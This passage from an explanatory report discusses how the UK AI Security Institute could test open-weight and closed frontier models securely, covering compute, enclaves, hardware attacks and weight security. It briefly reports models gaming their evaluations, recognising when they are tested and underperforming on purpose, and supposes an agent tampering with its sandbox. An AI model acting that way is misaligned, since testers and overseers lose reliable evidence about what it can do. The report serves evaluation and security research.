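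An air gap also makes routine tasks harder. Isambard-AI's users sign in through their own institutions, according to BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, but an air-gapped system needs its own accounts. A supplier's engineer also can't log in remotely to fix a fault.

In return, AISI could use its SECRET questions, provided the government had approved the system for them. For OFFICIAL questions, a connected network with all outside traffic blocked is probably enough.

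### How many chips a large model needs

Each parameter in a model is one number. If the model has one trillion parameters and stores each in 8 bits, or one byte, the weights take up

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 GB.

According to BriCS's *System Specifications*, each of Isambard-AI's graphics chips has 96 GB of memory, so the weights need

1,000 ÷ 96 = 10.4 chips,

or 11 in practice. Isambard-AI groups its chips into nodes of four, with 384 GB a node, so AISI would have to use at least three nodes.

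The model also needs working memory, mainly for the intermediate numbers it keeps for every token in a conversation. The amount depends on the design. Suppose a model has 60 layers and keeps 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token. By the end of the London test, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long and needs

60 × 2,048 × 200,000 bytes = 24.6 GB.

| Nodes | Chips | Total memory | Left after loading the weights | Conversations of this length at once |
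|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1,152 GB | 152 GB | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,536 GB | 536 GB | 21 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,920 GB | 920 GB | 37 |

The last column is an upper limit because the server software also needs some memory. Testers normally repeat a test many times, so the fourth node is well worth having.

Real deployments are about this size. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes a research tool published through a UK government GitHub account, reports running Kimi-K2.5, a one-trillion-parameter model, on four nodes of four chips each. It also reports using five nodes for GLM 5, whose 745 billion parameters would only just fit on two nodes at 8 bits per parameter.

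Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the memory needed for the weights, but it can change the model's answers. Testers who do this should report it with their scores.

AISI could own a system that runs a trillion-parameter model and keep it in a secure room, without needing a supercomputer. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs BriCS, values Isambard-AI's chips at about £25,000 each, so 16 would cost about £400,000 before servers, networking and cooling. BriCS limits each chip to 660 watts, so all 16 would draw about 10.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as one of Argyll's racks.

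### Isambard-AI and AISI's share of it

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer, with government funding. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips in 1,362 nodes, according to the university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. A model that runs on four nodes would therefore use about 0.3% of the machine.

Nearly 4,000 people used the machine in its first year, and every call for access was oversubscribed. A first-time applicant can get up to 10,000 chip-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. That would run a model on 16 chips for 26 days.

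DSIT promised AISI dedicated access to the AI Research Resource, the group of public AI computers that includes Isambard-AI, in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), so AISI shouldn't have to compete for time on them. AISI decides how to use its share, and the roadmap lists testing models among the purposes. But the roadmap doesn't specify how many chips AISI will get, so it is hard to tell whether the government has kept its promise.

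The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Zenith, a newer machine at the University of Cambridge, is already part of it, according to *Placing the Control Plane* (2026). Some of the new capacity will be cloud computing, and private companies may operate some of the supercomputers. AISI should therefore find out who operates each machine, even in a public programme, before sending it sensitive questions.

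#### What AISI has run there

AISI has used Isambard-AI since the machine's earliest pilots and calls it "a critical part of our AI safety research" in BriCS's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026), a draft conference programme. AISI's work there ranges from everyday coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs. The data-poisoning study ran on the machine, as did an AISI project on how depictions of AI in training data affect a model's later behaviour. AISI also gives some of its time on the machine to others, including Geodesic Research, a research group that thanks AISI for access in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026).

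These sources mostly concern research on models that AISI or its partners can train and modify, and none of them describes Isambard-AI as AISI's main test machine. AISI's research platform is on Amazon's cloud, and AISI doesn't need a supercomputer to test a closed model through an API.

### The limits of a shared academic machine

When AISI uses Isambard-AI, its prompts go from its own network to the university's. They stay in Britain and no AI developer receives them, but the people who administer the machine may be able to read them.

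The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* prohibit work above OFFICIAL. Users may handle OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material if they protect it themselves, because the university doesn't add the necessary controls automatically. The university doesn't back up users' files, so AISI would need its own copy of every log. It may also share users' material with UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds the machine.

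Users must agree to make their useful results public, which is reasonable for academics but awkward for a body that withholds some of its methods. AISI may have negotiated different terms, because the university allows some exceptions.

English law governs the contract, and English courts decide disputes about it, but that doesn't settle which other courts could order someone to hand over data. The terms also require users to obey US export controls, so those controls affect who may use a British university's computer.

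Some of this may improve. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the American company that built Isambard-AI, has been working on separating users' network traffic for secure research environments on the machine. BriCS is also preparing a service that will run models for users. This would save AISI effort, but AISI would again be sending its questions to an outside API, this one run by a British university.

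### Foreign chips and foreign weights

McIntosh-Smith argues that Britain needs its own AI computing because overseas companies have switched off access to major models without warning. He runs the machine that benefits, but the June order on Fable and Mythos supports his argument.

Isambard-AI is still largely American technology, including its Nvidia chips. Two other American companies, Dell and the chipmaker AMD, helped deliver Zenith. The US government could make it harder to get spare parts, software updates or the next generation of chips, but the installed machines would keep running.

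The leading open-weight models are also foreign. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Amazon's Ergo is American. A Chinese model on a British machine sends nothing to China as long as the security perimeter is not breached, and neither the Chinese nor the US government can recall a copy that AISI has downloaded. But AISI depends on foreign companies to keep publishing new models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

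### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines several tests. As of 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind closed models. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

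The gap grows each day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Averages vary less. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Open models are further behind at hacking, which matters more to the AI Security Institute (AISI). Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published that result in October, and the gap is at the upper end of the range AISI had measured earlier.

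The gap may also be wider on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. Public test questions can end up in training data, so the private figure is probably the better guide for AISI.

All these comparisons use closed models that customers can already buy. AISI also tests models before release, when the gap is longer still.

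### What local tests can and cannot answer

| Question | Can a local test answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could this open-weight model help someone make a weapon? | Yes | AISI has the same weights as anyone who might misuse them |
| Can someone remove its safeguards? | Yes | AISI can try on its own copy |
| Does a new test or grader work? | Mostly | A weaker model may not reveal faults in the hardest tasks |
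| Can a tester detect a model that is lying or underperforming on purpose? | Partly | A method that works on one model may fail on another |
| What can the newest closed model do? | No | AISI doesn't have the weights |
| Do a closed model's filters and account checks stop misuse? | No | They run on the developer's systems |

The first two questions would matter even if closed models didn't exist. The AI Security Institute warns that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates an irreversible risk, because nobody can take the copies back. It treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Tests of open models show how much of that time has passed.

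Running tests locally also lets researchers examine a model's internal workings. *ISA-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, used only open-weight models because closed ones show only their answers and an edited version of their reasoning. *vLLM-Lens* works with Inspect and can read a model's internal numbers while it answers. In one trial, it ran three lie detectors on 371 samples from Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes.

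Some of this work requires large models. According to *vLLM-Lens*, Read and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 could tell when it was being evaluated, but they didn't find these behaviours in smaller models. A tester with only one node might therefore miss them.

AISI has used Isambard-AI to study deliberate underperformance by AI models. Its researchers tried ten ways of detecting it and concluded that current methods may not be good enough. The more effective ones needed deep access to the model, which outside testers often lack. AISI has that access to every open-weight model it runs, but can't get it for Claude or GPT through an API.

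A reassuring result on an open model is weak evidence about a closed one, because a closed model several months ahead of Kimi might complete an attack on a simulated network that Kimi can't. AISI can use Kimi to check that the network works and the marking is fair, but it then has to run the same task on the closed model. If the task is classified SECRET, AISI has to persuade the developer to bring the model into an environment approved for SECRET material.

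## Testing closed models inside a protected environment

A model can answer a question only if one machine holds both the weights and the question in readable form. So if AISI wants to put its SECRET questions to a closed model, the developer has to risk exposing its weights or the government has to risk exposing its questions, and neither wants to.

In an ordinary API test, AISI risks exposing its test questions, because the developer's servers receive every prompt in readable form. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly. The opposite arrangement, in which the developer gives the tester its model weights, is very rare. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside tester that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that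 it could keep its questions private.

Software can also be secret, because the developer's code for running the model may reveal how the model works, and AISI's marking scheme may be more dangerous than its questions. The table sets out the main ways to run a test under these conditions. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that the computer's operator can't read.

| Arrangement | Who could read the questions | Who could copy the weights | Who could stop the test once it had begun |
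|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a government site | The government | The government, or a thief who got into the site | The government |
| Both secrets in an enclave | Only AISI, if the protection works | Only the developer, if the protection works | Whoever hosts the enclave |
| Tester on the developer's premises | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### Moving the weights to a government site

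In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The representative carried locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but even the 1,000 GB of a trillion-parameter model would fit on one disk, so a briefcase is a practical way to move weights.

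In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised to work with Microsoft to install a model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia chips, for researchers at Los Alamos and two other national laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the installation of the model's weights in August and explained that it had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year. A contractor manages the laboratory for the US government, so OpenAI's closed model now runs on a machine that OpenAI doesn't control.

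Los Alamos uses o3 for research, such as studying how plutonium ages, and didn't install it as a safety test. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), the chatbot has access to some of the US's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. Staff adopted it quickly, and one was surprised at how fast people came to depend on it. The public record therefore shows far more about how useful o3 was than about how dangerous it was.

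Even so, the installation is useful evidence for AISI that a leading developer will put closed weights on a classified government machine. Britain has the hardware to do the same. Isambard-AI has more than twice as many chips of the same type as that machine, although its terms forbid work classified above OFFICIAL.

Timing would be harder. OpenAI was already selling o3 when it took the weights to Los Alamos, and it had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory's announcement. To test a model before release, AISI would need the weights to arrive, load and run correctly within a few weeks.

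#### Nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has used classified knowledge to test closed models. From April 2024 its experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

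Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Amazon runs separate cloud regions for American classified work, so Claude's weights were probably in one of those. If so, a cloud company would have operated the machines, unlike at Los Alamos.

Anthropic didn't disclose what the testers found, but the work led to a new safeguard. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how, after a year of testing, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. NNSA wrote the list at a classification low enough to share. Anthropic turned it into a classifier and tested it on several hundred invented prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

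Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the invented prompts were harmful, whereas conversations about nuclear weapons are rare in real traffic. When Anthropic deployed the classifier, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second check, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, showed that these discussions were harmless.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as "security theater". She argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had nuclear secrets in its training data. This is a fair challenge to the classifier but a weaker objection to the testing, because a model might get close to a secret by combining public facts, and only someone who knows the secret can tell whether it has.

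After testing a model with SECRET questions, AISI could report its results the way NNSA did. NNSA told Anthropic what to look for without handing over its classified knowledge, and Anthropic then wrote its own test prompts from examples that NNSA could share. However, guidance that is vague enough to share may be too vague for a developer to fix every problem.

#### What a British version would need

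The US has since extended classified testing to more developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow CAISI to test the companies' models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

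For a British version, AISI would need a site approved for SECRET work, enough chips for the model, and staff or visiting engineers with the right clearance. The developer would also have to supply the software that runs the model. If AISI wanted to test the safeguards, the developer would have to include its filters too, because they aren't part of the weights. The US government could use export controls to stop the weights from leaving the US.

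The developer could also no longer withdraw the model during a test. AISI would like that, since its access to new models failed twice in 2026, but it would give a cautious company another reason to refuse. A contract could set a date for destroying the copy and let the developer's engineers watch. It could also restrict testers to sending prompts, so that nobody at the site could inspect the weights, but then AISI could not look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance.

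### Putting both secrets in an enclave

With an enclave, neither side has to hand its secret to the other. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. No software, including the cloud company's, can read the key. Engineers call this approach confidential computing.

Suppose AISI and an American developer used an enclave for the London test. The process would go roughly like this:

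1. Measurement. As the enclave starts, the processor calculates a hash of the first layer of software. Each layer then hashes the next one before handing over control.
2. Attestation. AISI sends the enclave a random number. The enclave sends back a report that contains the hashes, AISI's number and a new public key, with a signature that only a genuine chip can produce. The developer requests its own report in the same way.
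3. Key release. If the report passes AISI's checks, AISI encrypts its questions and sends the key over a connection that only this enclave can read. The developer does the same with the weights.
4. Execution. Both sides approve the test code, and the enclave unlocks the two secrets and runs the test.
5. Release of results. The enclave sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients, deletes everything else and shuts down.

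In a common design, the processor combines the hashes into one running value:

new value = hash(old value + hash of the next layer).

A change to any layer alters every value after it, so nobody can load a modified operating system and still produce the expected result. The random number stops anyone from deceiving AISI with an old report made before the machine was modified.

A matching hash helps only if AISI knows which software produces it. Ideally, every layer comes from public source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical file. AISI could then calculate the expected hashes itself or ask someone it trusts to do so. The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so AISI has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

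#### When the code is secret as well

The developer and AISI can check each other's code only if they can read it, but each may want to hide some of it. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer black out sensitive parts of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Any AI program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which reveal nothing about a company's design. AISI can hide parts of its marking code in the same way.

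Both sides also have to agree on which results each receives from the environment. If AISI receives complete transcripts, it learns as much as it would from an API. If the developer receives a score for every question, it may be able to work out which subjects AISI cares about. A total score would be safer to share but harder for the developer to act on.

#### The 2024 pilot with AISI and Anthropic

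OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an enclave on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. Anthropic and AISI each set up a server to hold their own material and provided a fake version of it, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material.

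The "real" model and data were also stand-ins. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2019, instead of Claude. AISI supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. The researcher could see the model's full design, which a developer wouldn't allow with a closed model.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing, checking and approving the code. If AISI changed its test 20 times and each change needed the same discussion, this work would take about nine hours.

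OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed its main goal, because neither organisation used it to protect a real secret. The pilot was still useful as a rehearsal, because it showed that getting the two organisations to agree was the slow part.

#### The 2026 test of Gemini

Google DeepMind went further in 2026 and put real weights in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that AVERI, an American auditing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute had each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions. AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

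This is the best evidence so far that a developer will accept an enclave, but AVERI still had to trust Google a great deal. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's private components with public ones would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, disclose all of this, and AVERI accepted the limits on inspecting the model's code.

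A government tester should probably ask for more. At a minimum, AISI would want someone other than the developer to verify the attestation, and a cloud company that doesn't own the model to host the test.

Other researchers have used enclaves to make test results easier to check. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The enclave signs a record linking the score to the exact model and test. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that got that score, which would stop a company from submitting a safer model for testing and selling a different one. NIST also plans to use OpenMined's software in research on private evaluations.

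#### Speed and size

Encryption slows the machines down a little. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at less than 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia and didn't measure it in the Gemini trial. In a 2024 benchmark of the H100 chip, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found losses below 10% for most requests to a language model. Most of the delay came from moving data on and off the chip, so long conversations with large models hardly slowed. A 5% loss would add about eight hours to a week of continuous testing, which AISI could easily accept.

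Model size is a bigger problem. The Gemini trial used one H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 of them, before counting the memory needed for conversations. Those chips would be spread across more than one machine, and the enclave would have to protect the connections between them. OpenMined warned after the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues list clusters of enclaves as future work.

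Agent tests add another difficulty because the sandbox has to run inside the enclave or exchange messages with it. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help: if a model tampered with its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. That seems optimistic, since the enclave hashes software as it loads, and an agent that later altered the running program wouldn't necessarily change that hash.

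#### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000, placed it between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with those keys can forge an attestation report, and the researchers showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. AISI could therefore accept a forged report as valid and send its questions to an unprotected machine.

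Intel and AMD replied that they hadn't designed these protections to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from Amazon, because Amazon guards its buildings and the bank doesn't see Amazon as a threat. It is less reassuring when the organisation that owns the building also wants to know what is in the enclave.

Some attacks need no physical access. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security centre, published StackWarp, an attack that lets someone who controls the host machine's software interfere with programs inside an AMD enclave. AMD released updates to fix it. Flaws like this are easier to manage because an attestation report includes the version of the chip's internal software, so AISI and the developer can refuse to send anything to a machine without the latest fixes.

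The location of an enclave matters because someone with physical access to the machine can attack it. AISI has to worry about someone opening the case if the machine is in the developer's data centre, and the developer has the same worry if it's in AISI's building. A locked room at a third party's site, which both sides could inspect, would be a sensible compromise.

#### What an enclave leaves unsolved

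Trask and colleagues say the system is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against the user. That assumption is safer for an American business than for AISI, which would usually be relying on two American companies that are both under the US government's power. It isn't clear that US law could force a chipmaker to vouch for a fake enclave, and there is no public case of anyone trying. An ordinary warrant to the cloud company alone should produce only encrypted data.

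For SECRET questions, AISI would have to build the enclave on a system approved for SECRET. The enclave's main purpose there would be to reassure the developer.

The developer can still decline to take part. One side has to host the enclave, and the host can switch it off at any time. If AISI hosted it, the developer couldn't stop a test already running but could refuse to load its weights for the next one.

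### Working on the developer's premises

AISI could instead test the model on the developer's own systems. The developer might give testers a room in its offices, or lend AISI a locked terminal that displays the developer's system and can't copy anything from it. The weights stay where they are, and the developer may then be willing to give testers more access than an API does, such as to the model's internal numbers or a version without filters.

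Testing at the developer's office protects the model's weights well but the test questions badly, because the developer's machines process everything the testers type. The developer could set aside a disconnected machine and erase its disks in front of the testers at the end, but AISI would have to trust that nothing else had recorded the session. If the office is in California, the test also takes place under American jurisdiction.

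It's also hard to do often. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) notes that studies of this kind typically need long legal agreements, a secure building or strict limits on the questions. The limits on questions are the most serious for AISI because they would weaken its independence.

#### RUSI's Access-Risk Matrix

Developers and testers have no standard way to decide how much access is safe. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to provide one in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. They consulted 39 experts, mainly through three workshops, and rated how far each kind of access could contribute to each kind of harm.

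They describe three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information or the ability to fine-tune the model, and white-box access opens up everything, including the weights. Part of their Access-Risk Matrix looks like this:

| What the tester can reach | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
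|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| The model's internals, read only | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| The model's internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |
| The machines that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Prompt-only access gets a medium rating for theft because someone can train a copy of a model on its answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous access overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user.

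The ratings are expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. The study covers only access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not by government regulators, so AISI can borrow from it but shouldn't treat it as a standard for government testers.

Most of the recommended controls would suit AISI, including passwords that expire automatically, security checks on staff, enclaves for access to weights, and systems that block file exports. But Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging and reviewing test sessions, and want developers to look for suspicious patterns in the queries. Both measures would show the developer what AISI was asking.

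One compromise would be to encrypt the session log and split the key between AISI and the developer, so that neither could open it alone. After a suspected theft, they could open it together to give the developer the evidence it needed. AISI's questions would otherwise stay private.

### Is an extra copy of the weights too dangerous?

Developers object that every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. RAND, an American research organisation, partly supports them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. They also define five security levels, according to the attackers a system should be able to resist:

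| RAND security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations |

A developer would want AISI's site to be at least as secure as its own. AISI's cloud research platform would be a poor choice, because AISI's own attack on it exposed the kind of insider weakness that level 3 should rule out. AISI fixed that weakness, but a developer would reasonably expect others.

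An air-gapped SECRET system would be much stronger, because the British government designs such systems to defend against highly capable attackers. But RAND's levels and the UK's classifications are different scales, so approval for SECRET wouldn't prove that a site had reached level 4 or 5. The developer would need to see the defences or trust someone who had.

Some invented numbers show how much the duration of the loan matters. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and a 1% chance each year of stealing them from a British site. If AISI keeps its copy for four weeks, the site's share of the risk is

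1% × 4 ÷ 52 = 0.08%.

The chance of a theft that year rises from 5% to about 5.07%. If AISI kept the copy all year, the chance would rise to nearly 6%. The calculation treats the two risks as independent and leaves out the copy's journey, when a thief might have the best opportunity. A foreign intelligence service would also target the easiest copy to steal, so a weak British site could be far more dangerous than its size suggested.

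The strength of the developer's objection also depends on the model. AWS already runs Claude Opus 5.5 in London, and the large cloud companies serve popular models from data centres in many countries, so one more well-guarded copy adds little risk. The objection is strongest for Mythos 5, which AWS offers in only one region, and for unreleased models, which may exist in even fewer places. These are also the models AISI most wants.

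If a site does need a network connection, it can at least make theft slow. Say it lets data out at no more than 10 megabits a second. A 1,000 GB model is 8 million megabits, so copying it would take

8,000,000 ÷ 10 = 800,000 seconds,

or a little over nine days. Security staff would have a good chance of noticing. Like Kata's cap on traffic, this limit would do almost nothing to protect AISI's own text.

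#### The UK's secure AI infrastructure programme

The British government has started work on several of these problems. In January 2026, its *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a joint research programme between DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, and asked companies and academics for ideas. The programme covers AI systems in general, not just safety tests. One of its aims is to make Britain a trusted place to develop and run advanced models.

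It lists eight possible research areas:

| Research area | How it could help with a closed-model test |
|---|---|
| Controlled links between systems of different trust levels | Moving results out of a SECRET site without letting the weights out |
| Trusted computing and attestation | Proving which software and weights a machine is running |
| Digital rights management for models | Making a copied set of weights harder to use elsewhere |
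| Verifiable confidential computing | Making enclaves more resistant to attack |
| Advanced cryptography | Exposing less of the questions and weights during a test |
| Monitoring the connections between AI chips | Spotting a thief who moves through a cluster |
| Monitoring whole AI systems | Detecting a break-in and working out what the intruder took |
| Defence against attacks through a model's answers | Stopping someone from copying a model by questioning it |

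Digital rights management could do the most to change developers' minds. Lending weights to AISI would look much less risky if a stolen copy wouldn't run outside the approved machines. But a chip needs the weights in readable form to use them, so this protection would rely on the same kind of hardware that TEE.fail defeated.

Replies were due by 28 February, could run to five pages and could not contain classified material. The government planned to use them to choose research priorities and set up technical pilots in a controlled environment. It said only that it "may" publish a short summary, without naming who had replied. Some secrecy is sensible for a programme about stopping spies, but a developer deciding whether to lend its weights would want to see how a British system had stood up to a serious attack. AISI could demonstrate this privately by inviting the developer's own security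 team to try to break in before any real weights arrived.
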